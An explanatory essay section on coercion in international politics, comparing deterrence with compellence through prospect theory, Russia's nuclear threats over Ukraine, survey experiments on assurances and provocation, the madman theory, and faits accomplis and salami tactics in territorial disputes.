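Before a challenge, the poor record of deterrence in crises is no reason to neglect the precautions that prevent them. The valley farmer, however, already faces a demand. General deterrence has failed in his case, and his opponent is probably more determined than the average neighbour. The evidence gives him little reason to expect his own warning to work better than the hill farmer's threat.

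### Why losses might make the difference

The historical comparisons can't keep everything else equal. Gary Schaub asked in 2004 whether deterring and compelling would differ if the payoffs were the same. Under expected utility theory, in which people weigh the value of each outcome by its probability, they wouldn't.

Suppose a strip of grazing land is worth 10 to a farmer, and his neighbour threatens him with a punishment worth −50 to him. If the neighbour is deterring him, the farmer doesn't have the strip and is deciding whether to take it. If the neighbour is compelling him, he already has the strip and is deciding whether to hand it over. In both cases he can either have the land and a probability p of being punished, or go without the land and be safe. He should defy the threat if 10 is greater than 50p, so the highest risk he should accept is 0.20 in both cases.

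Schaub's alternative was prospect theory, a psychological theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. As the political scientist Jack Levy explains, they tend to give losses more weight than comparable gains. Suppose the farmer gives losses double weight and considers the land and the punishment separately. When he is thinking of taking the strip, the land is a gain of 10 and the punishment feels like a loss of 100. He will defy the threat only if 10 is greater than 100p, so his limit is 0.10. When he is asked to hand the strip over, giving it up feels like a loss of 20, so he will defy the threat if 20 is greater than 100p, and his limit is 0.20.

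A neighbour therefore has to convince the farmer that the risk of punishment exceeds 10% to keep him off the land, but 20% to make him leave it. This difference supports Schelling's claim without relying on deadlines, clear demands or saving face. The argument also applies to contests in which both sides can wait, where the critical-risk formula gave the defender no advantage merely for being the defender.

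But the advantage is small compared with the difference between someone who has a lot to lose and someone who doesn't. In the dispute over the dam, the hill farmer stood to gain 40 and risked losing 10, which gave him a limit of 0.80. If his losses count double, he will press on as long as 40 × (1 − p) is greater than 20p, so his limit falls to about 0.67. The valley farmer's limit stays at 0.04, because conceding and being flooded are both losses to him, and doubling both leaves their ratio unchanged. The hill farmer would have to weigh losses 96 times as heavily as gains for his limit to fall to the valley farmer's. Loss aversion could settle a dispute between people with similar stakes, but it would hardly restrain someone with almost nothing to lose.

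The result also depends on the reference point. *Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining*, which builds loss aversion into a formal model of bargaining, examines four plausible types of reference point for such disputes. If the hill farmer believes the valley once belonged to his family, he may see going without it as a loss, and would then resist giving up his claim as stubbornly as the valley farmer resists giving up the land. Applying the theory to governments adds another assumption, since several officials with different reference points may have to agree on what to do.

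### Russia's threats over Ukraine

Russia has tried both deterrence and compellence in the same war. When it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, President Vladimir Putin warned anyone who stood in its way of consequences "such as you have never seen in your entire history". Most people took this as a veiled nuclear threat. He had overseen exercises with Russia's strategic nuclear forces five days earlier.

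Idarand (2025) points out in *For as Long as It Works* that Russian strategists don't separate deterrence from compellence. They put both under "strategic deterrence", which also includes diplomatic and economic pressure and can include a limited use of force. But Russia's aims in the war were different enough to consider separately. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* describes Russia as trying to coerce Ukraine and deter the West.

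Russia's first aim was to keep NATO armies out of the war, which is deterrence in the ordinary sense. NATO governments sent weapons to Ukraine but did not send their armies to fight. This looks like Russia's clearest success, but, as usual with deterrence, nobody knows what would have happened without the threats. NATO had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine, and its members might have stayed out of a war with Russia anyway. Russia's arsenal might also have deterred them even if Putin had said nothing about it, in which case general deterrence worked and his speeches added little.

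Russia's effort to stop arms deliveries was partly deterrence and partly compellence, because its officials made nuclear threats about both new types of weapon and support that had already begun. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that Russia would regard F-16 fighters as a nuclear threat because some NATO F-16s can carry nuclear bombs. Putin made a similar claim about British depleted uranium shells, which are not nuclear weapons.

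Idarand concludes that the threats created enough uncertainty to prevent quicker and more decisive support. The threats affected which weapons Western governments sent, when, and on what conditions. But Ukraine eventually received most of the systems that people had called game-changers, including tanks, fighters, and cruise and short-range ballistic missiles. Blank (2025), in *Vladimir Putin’s endless nuclear threats are a sign of Russian weakness*, also judges that the threats only partially deterred Western countries.

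Western governments increased their support a little at a time, in effect using salami tactics against Russia's red lines. No single shipment of tanks was worth a nuclear war to Moscow, much as no single field was worth a flood to the valley farmer. But one can't attribute all of the delay to Putin's threats of escalation, because crews also needed training, stocks were limited and governments had to win over their own voters.

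Russia was least successful at forcing concessions from Ukraine. During a successful Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022, Putin said he would use "all available means" to defend Russian land, in which he included the occupied parts of Ukraine, and that he wasn't bluffing. Russian officials claimed that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material, and some in the West feared that Moscow was creating a pretext for a nuclear attack. Ukraine still retook the city of Kherson in November, and Russia did not use a nuclear weapon.

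Ukraine also had good reason to distrust any promise that a concession would be the last. Russia had promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders and not to threaten it with force, but broke that promise in 2014, when it took Crimea, and again in 2022.

The order of these results fits Schelling's argument. Russia did best at keeping others out, less well at stopping what they were doing and worst at making Ukraine give something up. More recent assessments suggest that the threats then lost force. *Russia's Nuclear Signalling Problem* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, describes how Western governments came to treat as routine some actions they had once considered escalatory. Russia was still making threats in March 2026, when, according to Real Clear Defense's *Escalation Without Detonation* (2026), former president Dmitry Medvedev accused Britain and France of planning to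 transfer nuclear weapons and threatened a "symmetrical response".

Analysts differ over why the effect faded. Idarand emphasises that Russia seldom followed its words with action. When Putin put his nuclear forces on a "special regime of combat duty" soon after the invasion, nobody saw any change in how Russia deployed its weapons, and the United States saw no need to respond. Russian officials also contradicted one another, at times denying that anyone had made nuclear threats, although Idarand suspects that some of the confusion was deliberate.

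Desyatnikov (2026), in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, gives more weight to the change of government in Washington. He thinks the threats constrained support under President Joe Biden but failed to intimidate President Donald Trump and had backfired by late October 2025. If he is right, the result depended on whom Russia threatened as well as on what it wanted.

The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia only intimidates with nuclear weapons* reports that Russia's leaders are frustrated that their nuclear threats have not produced the results they wanted. The service considers Russia highly unlikely to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Estonia borders Russia and has an interest in persuading its allies not to be intimidated, so its judgement that the threats are mostly bluster deserves some caution. But analysts elsewhere agree that Russia got much less than it wanted.

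The war is also a poor test of Schelling's distinction because the stakes changed along with the type of threat. A NATO army fighting in Ukraine would have endangered Russia far more than a shipment of tanks did, and Ukraine had far more to lose by surrendering land than NATO had by keeping its troops out. The same Russian threats might well have succeeded, and the same ones failed, even if deterring were no easier than compelling.

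## Why do targets refuse, and does a reputation for recklessness change their minds?

Someone who fully believes a threat may still refuse the demand if he expects to suffer nearly as much after giving in. Suppose a gang demands 10 from a shopkeeper and threatens to wreck his shop, which would cost him 100. He puts the chance of an attack at 30% if he refuses and 5% if he pays. Refusing costs him 30 on average and paying costs 10 + 5, or 15, so he pays.

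Later a larger gang takes over the street and makes the same demand. The shopkeeper thinks it is 60% likely to attack if he refuses, but also 55% likely to attack if he pays. Refusing now costs him 60 and paying costs 65, so he keeps his money. The larger gang frightens him more and gets nothing. He should pay only if

(risk if he refuses − risk if he pays) × harm > demand

The risk a target runs after paying depends on what Schelling called the assurance, the gang's promise to stop if it is paid. A gang can therefore fail because nobody believes its threats or because nobody believes that promise.

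### Fear of the next demand

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro measured both beliefs in a survey experiment. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to advise their government in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. If the United States refuses, China will harass American forces in the East China Sea to push them out of the region.

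The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some respondents read that China had the stronger forces in the region, and others that the United States did. All respondents read that China and Vietnam had divided another group of islands in 2020, but some read that China had kept to the agreement since then, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

Respondents then rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to harass American forces if the United States refused and if it gave way. Chinese military superiority raised the rating for refusal by 0.40 points and the rating for giving way by 0.18. This widened the gap between the two ratings by about 0.22 points, and respondents became less willing to resist. A record of restraint widened the gap more, because it lowered the rating for giving way by 0.34 points and hardly changed the rating for refusal. It made respondents about 13%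 less willing to resist.

Both results fit the shopkeeper's reasoning, but strength still helped China on balance, even though it made China's assurances less believable. Cebul and colleagues point out that the typical respondent thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat, which left plenty of room for greater strength to make the threat more convincing. If everyone already believed the threat, extra strength might mostly increase the fear of further demands. The study did not test this, and its respondents were members of the public giving advice about islands that another country administers. Leaders may think further ahead, or care more about their own territory.

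Sechser had earlier called the strong challenger's difficulty "Goliath's Curse". He argued in 2010 that weak states resist strong ones to gain a reputation for toughness, which may discourage later demands. For this reason, a weak state might even fight a war it expects to lose. In 2016 he reported that targets were more likely to resist challengers that were close by, had attacked them before or could send forces a long way. One would expect such challengers to be especially frightening, so the resistance is hard to explain unless targets feared what the challengers might do next.

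Cebul and colleagues think a target need not care about its reputation to behave this way. It may expect the challenger to keep coming back whether or not it concedes, and prefer to keep what it has in the meantime. Sechser's shopkeeper refuses in the hope that the gang will try next door, while theirs expects the gang to break the window even if it is paid.

The selection effect may explain why challengers that outspent their targets on arms did worse in Sechser's data. Goliath's Curse suggests that these challengers may instead have had more trouble convincing targets that one concession would be enough. The success rates can't distinguish between the two explanations.

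Iraq's dispute with the United States over its weapons programmes shows how a target can lose faith in assurances. In the 1990s the Iraqi minister Tariq Aziz complained to United Nations inspectors that Iraq had no guarantee against another attack, whether or not it complied. The political scientist Robert Jervis thought the administration of George W. Bush deepened this distrust by refusing to promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he gave up the forbidden weapons. Libya's leader, Muammar al-Qaddafi, received assurances before he dismantled his nuclear programme in 2003. Eight years later the United States joined the military intervention that led to his overthrow and death, which must have made other targets less willing to trust such assurances.

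### Provocation

A threat can also make its target angry. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) asked whether coercion can make its targets more willing to fight, even though it gives them more reason to expect losses. In February 2016 they had 1,761 Americans, recruited online, each read one of five versions of a dispute over American military flights in the East China Sea.

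In one version nothing further happened, and 40% of respondents were willing to use force to back up the American claim. In another, China shot down an American plane and killed the pilot, and support for force rose to 64%. The share willing to accept at least a low risk of war rose from 42% to 58%, and the share willing to accept some military deaths rose from 27% to 38%. Respondents who read about the attack were more willing to fight even though they expected about ten more American deaths to follow.

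The attack might have changed respondents' minds by teaching them something about China. To test this, Dafoe and colleagues wrote two versions of a story in which a Chinese plane made several dangerously close passes at an American one. The planes narrowly missed each other in one version, and collided in the other, killing the American pilot. The difference was only luck, and respondents drew much the same conclusions about China's strength and intentions from both, but support for force was 46% after the near miss and 58% after the collision. The collision also made people more willing to bear economic costs, though its effects on their tolerance for deaths and for the risk of war could have been due to chance.

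In the remaining version, a pilot died when his plane crashed in a storm on a routine patrol. Respondents were no more willing to fight after reading this, so people were not just trying to make a death worthwhile by winning the dispute. When asked for their reasons, respondents who had read about the attack or the collision gave more weight to punishing China and honouring the dead pilot, and less to the risk of war. The researchers conclude that honour, revenge and concern for reputation probably explain the effect, but they couldn't separate these motives.

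The experiment tested deadly incidents, not spoken threats, and its closest case to a threat without harm was the near miss. Support for force was six percentage points higher after a near miss than when nothing happened, but with about 350 people in each group, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The evidence on provocation by words alone is historical. When French agents demanded bribes from American diplomats in the XYZ Affair of the 1790s, Americans were furious and took up the slogan "Millions for defense but not one cent for tribute".

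If people generally react this way, brinkmanship is less reliable than the arithmetic of critical risk implies. In that arithmetic, the valley farmer's limit stayed the same while the hill farmer raised the risk of a flood by repeatedly shutting the sluice gate. But if one closure drowned a farmhand, the valley farmer might raise his limit too, and accept a much greater danger rather than give in to the man responsible.

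A defender who matches the risk may provoke the challenger in the same way. Restraint after an incident can limit the damage. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet forces shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed its pilot. Kennedy's commanders wanted to strike back, but he held off and continued bargaining. Dafoe and colleagues also list several incidents in which a public apology reduced tension, including NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

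### The madman theory

If ordinary threats fail because carrying them out would do the threatener too much harm, he might do better by seeming not to care about that harm. Ellsberg developed this idea in a 1959 lecture called "The Political Uses of Madness". He described how a blackmailer could benefit from seeming mad, either because his victim thought him so unpredictable that there was at least a 1% chance of his doing any given thing, or because his victim thought him perfectly predictable but indifferent to the horrors of war.

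A 1% chance that a threat will be carried out is enough to move some targets. The valley farmer would give up a single field rather than run a risk above 0.4%, so a hill farmer who seemed 1% likely to blow up the dam in a fit of temper could get the field. He could not get two-fifths of the farm, which the valley farmer would give up only if the risk were above 4%. He also could not get the single field if the valley farmer expected him to keep returning until he had the whole farm, because the valley farmer would then resist unless the risk were above 10%.

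Richard Nixon named the idea the madman theory in a conversation that his aide H.R. Haldeman later recalled. Nixon said he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to end the war. His staff would let slip that they couldn't restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. Nixon predicted that the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, would be in Paris within two days, begging for peace. Ellsberg did not believe that Nixon had got the idea from him. He told McManus that he had meant his lecture as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave (*Revisiting the Madman Theory*, 2019).

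### Nixon's secret alert

In October 1969 Nixon tried to frighten the Soviet Union, North Vietnam's main arms supplier, into helping him end the war. He had privately warned North Vietnam that he would take strong measures if peace talks made no progress by 1 November. He then shelved the offensive he had been considering, partly because of opposition to the war at home. Instead he raised the readiness of American nuclear forces for about two weeks, and late in the month bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew patrols over the far north.

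Nixon hoped that Soviet leaders would notice the 1969 nuclear alert, conclude that he was about to do something drastic and press North Vietnam to settle. No one has traced any such Soviet pressure to the alert, and the United States did not sign a peace agreement until January 1973.

Nixon's alert signaled danger without a clear demand, whereas Kennedy had at least told the Soviets to remove their missiles from Cuba. Even if the Soviets had guessed what Nixon wanted, they could not simply order North Vietnam to make peace, because its leaders were fighting for their own aims.

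Secrecy made Nixon's show of recklessness less convincing. He wanted Soviet intelligence to see the alert but didn't want Americans to, so his forces had to avoid anything that would alarm the public. A president who is this careful about appearances does not look out of control. The Soviets could also read about the protests in American cities. McManus cites Sechser and Fuhrmann's conclusion that Nixon, Khrushchev and the North Korean leadership all failed to persuade their opponents that they were mad enough to carry out nuclear threats.

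### Mad about one thing or about everything

These failures might mean only that madness is hard to fake. McManus argued that when opponents do believe a leader is mad, the effect depends on the kind of madness they see. A leader may weigh consequences carefully but have extreme aims, or may sometimes act without weighing consequences. Either trait may appear only over certain issues or under provocation, or it may affect everything the leader does. She expected madness to help in bargaining only when it was limited.

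| How the leader seems to decide | Limited to some issues or occasions | General |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs consequences, but has extreme aims | Helpful: Hitler in 1938 | Harmful: Saddam Hussein before the 2003 war |
| Sometimes ignores consequences | Possibly helpful: Khrushchev in 1958–59 | Harmful: Qaddafi in the 1980s |

The shopkeeper's calculation shows why. If a gangster is obsessed with one unpaid debt, refusing him is dangerous, but paying him off should end the matter. If he enjoys wrecking shops, paying him gives the shopkeeper little protection.

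In September 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, privately described Hitler as "half mad", but after meeting him told the cabinet he had seen no signs of insanity. Chamberlain was certain that Hitler would fight for the Sudetenland, the German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. Hitler also assured him that it was his last territorial ambition in Europe. McManus found that British officials repeatedly expressed the hope that Hitler wanted only to unite Germans, which made it seem that giving way could bring peace. Chamberlain may have exaggerated his confidence that Hitler's aims were limited to win over colleagues, but that suggests the limits mattered to them. The hope ended when German troops occupied Prague the following March, and Britain then promised to help defend Poland.

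Khrushchev's reputation for recklessness swayed the British government during the Berlin crisis, but not the more determined American one. He seemed emotional to Western officials when he demanded in 1958 that their forces leave West Berlin. Secretary of State Dulles had earlier told colleagues that Khrushchev was drunk much of the time and could be expected to commit irrational acts. Few thought he wanted a war, but many feared that he might start one in a temper. The British were alarmed enough to favour recognising East Germany and negotiating new terms of access to the city. President Eisenhower thought that backing down would gravely damage the United States, and he accepted the risk. Khrushchev dropped his ultimatum in September 1959.

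American leaders came to think that no concession would make Saddam Hussein safe. British intelligence analysts thought he calculated rationally but had an appetite for power and risk. The Clinton administration believed it could contain him, but officials under Bush believed he would always want more, so his decision to readmit weapons inspectors in late 2002 did not reassure them. Reagan, who called Qaddafi the "mad dog of the Middle East", bombed Libya in 1986 after an attack on a Berlin discotheque. The targets included the barracks where Qaddafi lived, and the White House had prepared a statement in case he died.

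These cases make McManus's argument plausible, as she intended, but they can't test it very well. Hitler was bargaining with governments that dreaded another war, whereas Saddam and Qaddafi faced a superpower that could attack them at little risk to itself. The two dictators might have fared just as badly if everyone had thought them sane. The Iraq war had other causes, including the changed mood in Washington after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

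### Counting the madmen

*Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus 2020) provides a broader test, using news reports to measure how mad leaders seemed to others. McManus published corrected results after finding an error in her measure of military strength. The data include 62,384 observations of one leader facing another, most of them from years without conflict. Including those years avoids a problem with studies of deterrence in crises, which leave out challengers who never started one.

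McManus found that other states were more likely to start a military dispute with a leader who had a reputation for madness. Leaders with a slight reputation were about 1.4 times as likely to become targets as those with none. On the statistical model's scale, the effect of a strong reputation was about five times as large. The models controlled for how often each leader had recently started disputes. The result could also arise if governments call an enemy mad because they already plan to attack him, but it held when McManus left out quotations and when she used only sources from outside the United States.

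The evidence on what happens once a dispute begins is weaker. Targets were more likely to hit back when the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness, but such leaders started only about 14 of the 759 disputes in the data. The effect disappeared when McManus averaged each leader's reputation over five or ten years. It also disappeared when she kept only disputes in which the initiator wanted to change the status quo, which are the disputes most like compellence. So we can't conclude from her figures that seeming mad makes a challenger's demands less likely to succeed.

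McManus did find that seeming slightly mad appeared to help leaders of weaker countries. Targets were less likely to hit back against leaders who seemed slightly mad and whose countries had less than about 40% of the two sides' combined military strength. A weak country is less able to exploit a concession, so people may be less afraid of what its leader will do next, even if he seems a little unstable. McManus takes this as a sign that much of the harm from seeming mad comes from mistrust of a leader's assurances, though the same pattern did not appear in her results on who gets attacked.

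Schwartz's *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023) is more favourable to the theory. In five survey experiments, he found that being seen as mad gave a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign opponents, but also did the leader significant harm at home, which could cancel those advantages. That harm may help explain why a president would want to hide a performance like Nixon's from his own voters. Experiments are better than historical data at isolating the effect of seeming mad, because the researcher can keep everything else the same. But a respondent who reads about one dispute may think less about future disputes than a government that has to deal with the leader for years.

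Some leaders still appear to use the strategy. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026) interprets President Trump's alternation between announcements of peace with Iran and further military action as an open version of what Nixon did in secret. It is difficult to tell from outside whether a leader is following this strategy or just changing his mind.

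### Should a defender seem reckless?

In deterrence, a defender can usually give assurance easily, since he only has to leave the other side alone. A general reputation for madness undermines that assurance. A neighbour who thinks the defender might attack at any time no longer feels safe staying at home, and may begin to see striking first as prudent. American officials reasoned roughly this way about Saddam, who by 2002 was mainly trying to keep what he had. In McManus's data, even a slight reputation for madness was associated with more attacks, and she describes its effect on general deterrence as purely harmful.

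This is an average, so a fearsome reputation may still have protected some individual leaders. But it is a serious objection to matching a reckless opponent by cultivating a reckless image, because that image would harm the defender's dealings with every neighbour, including those who had never threatened him.

Being easy to provoke over one thing is different from being reckless in general. In 1910, when asked for the smallest British force that would be of practical help against Germany, the French general Ferdinand Foch requested a single soldier and promised to make sure he was killed. Foch was counting on the anger that Dafoe and colleagues later measured, and the trip-wire in West Berlin relied on it too.

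The American position in Berlin in 1958–59 comes close to the limited extremity that McManus considers most useful. Eisenhower regretted that his country had committed itself so strongly to half a city, but he was prepared to risk a general war over it. Khrushchev could believe this without thinking him mad in any other respect. Since the Americans were not demanding the other half, Khrushchev could avoid the danger by leaving things as they were.

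## What if the status quo is disputed, or changed before the defender can react?

Eisenhower's soldiers were already in West Berlin when Khrushchev told them to leave, so Eisenhower could refuse by keeping them there. A challenger who expects that sort of refusal can take what he wants without first demanding it, leaving the defender to decide whether to fight for it.

A *fait accompli*, French for "accomplished fact", is a limited gain that someone takes without permission, hoping the victim will put up with it rather than escalate. The political scientist Dan Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, illustrates it with an armed criminal who meets a wealthy man holding his wallet. The criminal can shoot the man and take the wallet, which is brute force. He can demand the wallet and threaten to shoot, which is coercion. Or he can grab it and bet that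 the man won't attack him to get it back, which is a *fait accompli*.

A grab avoids most of the difficulties Schelling saw in compelling. The criminal needs no deadline, he doesn't have to promise that he won't ask for more, and his victim doesn't have to hand over anything in public. Nobody has to believe a threat, although Altman notes that credibility helps the taker keep what he has taken.

In early 2014, soldiers without insignia occupied Ukraine's Crimean peninsula. Russia annexed it in March, gambling that neither Ukraine nor NATO would fight to get it back. Russia could instead have massed troops on the border and demanded the peninsula. Colas (2022), in *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, estimates that Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and nearly all of its navy, and counts one Ukrainian casualty.

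### Land grabs and demands for land

States have gained territory far more often by fait accompli than by threat. *By fait accompli, not coercion* (Altman, 2017) found 112 land grabs by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 cases in which a publicly declared threat induced a government to give up territory.

These figures count the gains each method produced, so they don't measure how often either one fails. They also omit land that a government gave up after a private warning, and they count every gain equally, though the Sudetenland, which Hitler got by threats, was worth far more than a typical disputed islet. Still, the gap is nearly nine to one, so research on threats alone misses most of these gains.

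Altman's book *Taking Territory* extends the data to 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), states before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area, whereas more recent challengers tend to seize a small area and then try to avoid a war. Colas, using Altman's earlier research, counts four attempts since 1945 to absorb a whole state by brute force, compared with 65 limited land grabs.

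Small seizures can still end in war. The book attributes many of the wars since 1945 to faits accomplis in which the challenger misjudged the response. It also finds that the motives often involved image, domestic politics or the ambitions of military officers. An officer hoping for promotion may accept risks that his government would consider too great for the value of the land.

### The victim has to compel

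Before the theft, the wealthy man only had to keep hold of his wallet, but now he has to make an armed man give it back. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) quotes Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing on this reversal: "The former defender is now the potential challenger". The thief can wait, while the victim has to make the next move and risk starting a fight.

In *既成事実化への対応策としての強要・強制外交*, a study of compellence as a response to faits accomplis, Onishi (2023) examined the 104 threats since 1945 in Sechser's dataset. He found ten that sought to undo a change another state had already made, of which only one succeeded.

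| Year | What had changed | Who demanded its reversal | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 | Saudi Arabia occupied Buraimi | Britain | Britain retook it in 1955 |
| 1956 | Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal | Britain and France | Egypt kept the canal |
| 1962 | The Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba | United States | The Soviets withdrew them |
| 1965 | Pakistan occupied part of the Rann of Kutch | India | Pakistan left, but won the land in arbitration |
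| 1967 | Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran | Israel | Israel reopened them by force |
| 1969 | Israel had occupied Sinai in 1967 | Egypt | Israel still held it at the ceasefire |
| 1981 | Syria put anti-aircraft missiles in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley | Israel | Israel destroyed them in 1982 |
| 1982 | Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands | Britain | Britain retook them |
| 1990 | Iraq annexed Kuwait | United States | A coalition drove Iraq out in 1991 |
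| 1998 | Eritrea occupied Badme | Ethiopia | Ethiopia retook it in 1999 |

One success in ten is below the rate for all post-war threats in the dataset, which is about a third, but if each of the ten had a one-in-three chance, one success or none would still occur about 10% of the time. Onishi also includes changes made with a great deal of force, such as the invasion of Kuwait, which Altman treats as brute force and not as a fait accompli. The one success, Cuba, involved a bargain over the missiles in Turkey.

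A selection effect gives good reason to expect a low rate, though. Most governments that go ahead with a seizure have already decided that the victim won't fight, or that they could cope if it did. Onishi found at least one of these beliefs in all nine failures, and neither was easy to change. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, thought even the Anglo-French ultimatum of 1956 was a bluff, and was astonished when the attack came.

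Successfully seizing territory can also make it harder to give back. According to Onishi, Argentina's military rulers had planned to land on the Falklands, expel the British garrison and officials, withdraw their own troops and then negotiate. But the occupation was so popular at home that they announced they would never leave. In prospect theory's terms, giving up the islands would now be a loss.

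Victims who act do much better than those who only threaten. In about a third of cases, the victim of a land grab makes no immediate attempt to reverse it, but victims who do try usually succeed. The seizer expected an easy conquest and tends to give up when it proves difficult. Colas likewise concludes from Altman's research that a vigorous military response is often enough to make a seizure fail. This is compatible with Onishi's result, because in six of his nine failures somebody later undid the change by force. The success rate may also be high partly because victims choose to fight mainly when they expect to win.

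This is not very reassuring for a cautious defender. He could refuse a demand without acting, but he usually has to fight to reverse a seizure, and he may have good reasons not to. Victims tend to hold back when the land isn't vital and they hope for a better settlement later, or when they face a more pressing danger. Ngo (2024), in *Responding to Fait Accompli*, used records of a Ukrainian cabinet meeting to study why Kyiv did not try to retake Crimea at once. He attributes the decision to how Kyiv valued the territory and to the strategic advantages of restraint, and thinks that Russia's speed and sparing use of force made the seizure especially effective.

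Occasionally the victim or its allies can apply pressure without fighting. Schelling tells how French forces occupied part of northern Italy in 1945, against Allied plans, and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told General de Gaulle that the French army would get no more supplies until it left. The French withdrew because they depended completely on those supplies. Few victims have that much leverage over an aggressor.

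### One slice at a time

A challenger who wants more than he can safely seize at once can take it in pieces. Schelling illustrated this with a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in. If nobody objects, he stands up, and no more of him is in the water than before. Then he starts wading, at first no deeper, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

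These are salami tactics. Maass traces the term to the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who boasted in the 1940s that he had made his rivals abandon one part of their own party after another, "cutting them off like slices of salami". Maass uses the term for repeated, limited faits accomplis between rivals. His examples include China extending its control in the South China Sea through patrols and construction, and Russia gradually moving border fences in Georgia.

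Salami tactics work partly because nobody can define a commitment in complete detail. Schelling observed that no country would go to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wandered over its border. A challenger can therefore test a commitment with an incursion that looks like an accident. The challenger apologises and withdraws if the defender objects, and otherwise returns and treats the first incursion as a precedent.

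In Maass's model, the victim of a slice compares what he would lose by retaliating with what he could expect to save, including any later slices. Suppose the valley farmer finds that his neighbour has moved a fence and taken a strip worth 4. If he tears the fence down, he will lose 10 in legal fees and injuries, and have a 50% chance of getting the strip back. If he expects no further trouble, he would lose 10 to save an average of 2, so he should leave the fence alone. But if he expects to lose another 40 to later encroachments, and thinks that a successful stand now would prevent them, he would save an average of 0.5 × (4 + 40) = 22, so he should fight.

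On these figures, he should tolerate the fence unless he expects later losses of more than 16. The neighbour therefore has an incentive to claim that this strip is the last one. Hitler defended his annexation of Austria in 1938 by appealing to national self-determination, a principle that seemed to limit what he would want. A challenger can also blame an incursion on private citizens or a lost patrol.

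Recklessness also helps the neighbour here. If he owns the dam, and tearing down the fence would create a 2% risk of the flood in which the valley farmer would lose 1,000, retaliation adds 20 to the farmer's expected loss. The farmer should now put up with the fence unless he expects later losses of more than 56. A reckless opponent who would have struggled to get the strip by demanding it can take it, then use his recklessness to deter the owner from taking it back.

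Salami tactics have limits. The more slices a challenger takes, and the more brazenly he takes them, the harder it is to believe that he wants only one more. He also has to guess how much each slice matters to the victim. Schelling thought the Soviets had used these tactics in Cuba for a long time before they put in missiles and discovered that American tolerance had a limit.

### Keeping the defender's position

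A defender does better to prevent a seizure than to reverse one. He can keep people in the disputed area, detect encroachments early, make them physically difficult and be clear about where the line is, though none of these is enough alone.

Altman thinks that trip-wires are often the best deterrent to faits accomplis, with West Berlin as the precedent. If ten soldiers are stationed on an islet, a challenger cannot occupy it without attacking them. Colas reports that most land grabs since 1990 were of places without a garrison. This pattern may exaggerate how much protection a garrison gives, because governments put troops in places they value and would fight for anyway.

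Presence also has to be continuous. In 1999 Pakistani forces occupied mountain positions around Kargil, in Kashmir, that Indian troops had left for the winter. Altman points out that China could do the same in the disputed Spratly Islands when bad weather forces other countries to evacuate their outposts.

Sending troops to an empty island may itself look like a fait accompli. Altman considers the lack of Japanese troops on the Senkakus a serious weakness, but he warns that stationing them there would be risky and will become riskier as China grows stronger. A small state also can't safely rely on its friends to defend its islands. Altman counts 36 seizures of islands since 1918, and in the past century no third party fired a shot to defend the victim of one.

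Early detection gives the defender a chance to act before the change is complete. The Americans found the missile sites in Cuba before the Soviets had finished them, which left time for a blockade. If Kennedy had learned of them only when every missile was ready to fire, he would have been trying to reverse a much more dangerous situation. But early detection helps only a defender who is able and willing to act in time.

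Denial can also defeat a grab, as a chain on a wallet would. However, few states can guard every reef and mountain pass, and Altman recommends focusing on deterrence and reversal rather than defence. Maass argues that a challenger gains most from changes that are hard to undo. If so, a defender can also prepare to undo them quickly.

Vague lines seem to attract land grabs. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 were in geographical grey areas, either islands between two countries or places where the border was unclear. We can't say how much such areas raise the danger without knowing how many borders have them. Altman argues that grey areas make it easier to gain something without provoking a war, and he describes crises as a search for ways to advance without attacking.

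Yet Altman also warns that stating a policy clearly does not solve every problem. In January 2017 Rex Tillerson, soon to become the American secretary of state, told senators that China must stop building islands in the South China Sea and would not have access to those it had built. China already held those islands, so denying it access would have meant compelling it, however firmly the policy was stated. A challenger can also see from a precise line exactly how much he can take. Schelling suggested that a country unable to draw clear lines everywhere might deter small encroachments by occasionally overreacting to one, like an owner who sets a few booby traps at random. But this would make a defender look less predictable to neighbours who had no plans to encroach, which is part of the danger of a reputation for madness.

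### Who was defending Berlin?

The argument so far assumes that everyone can tell which side is defending the status quo. In Berlin between 1958 and 1961, both sides could claim to be defending it.

For the Western governments, the status quo was their garrison in West Berlin and free access to it across East Germany, which they had had since defeating Germany in 1945. Khrushchev demanded that they leave, so to them he was the challenger. The Soviet government saw the city as a relic of a wartime occupation that should have ended years before. Well over 100,000 East Germans a year were also leaving for the West, many through Berlin. If nobody acted, the West would keep its position and East Germany would go on losing workers. The Soviets could therefore say they were trying to protect East Germany from a loss that was already happening.

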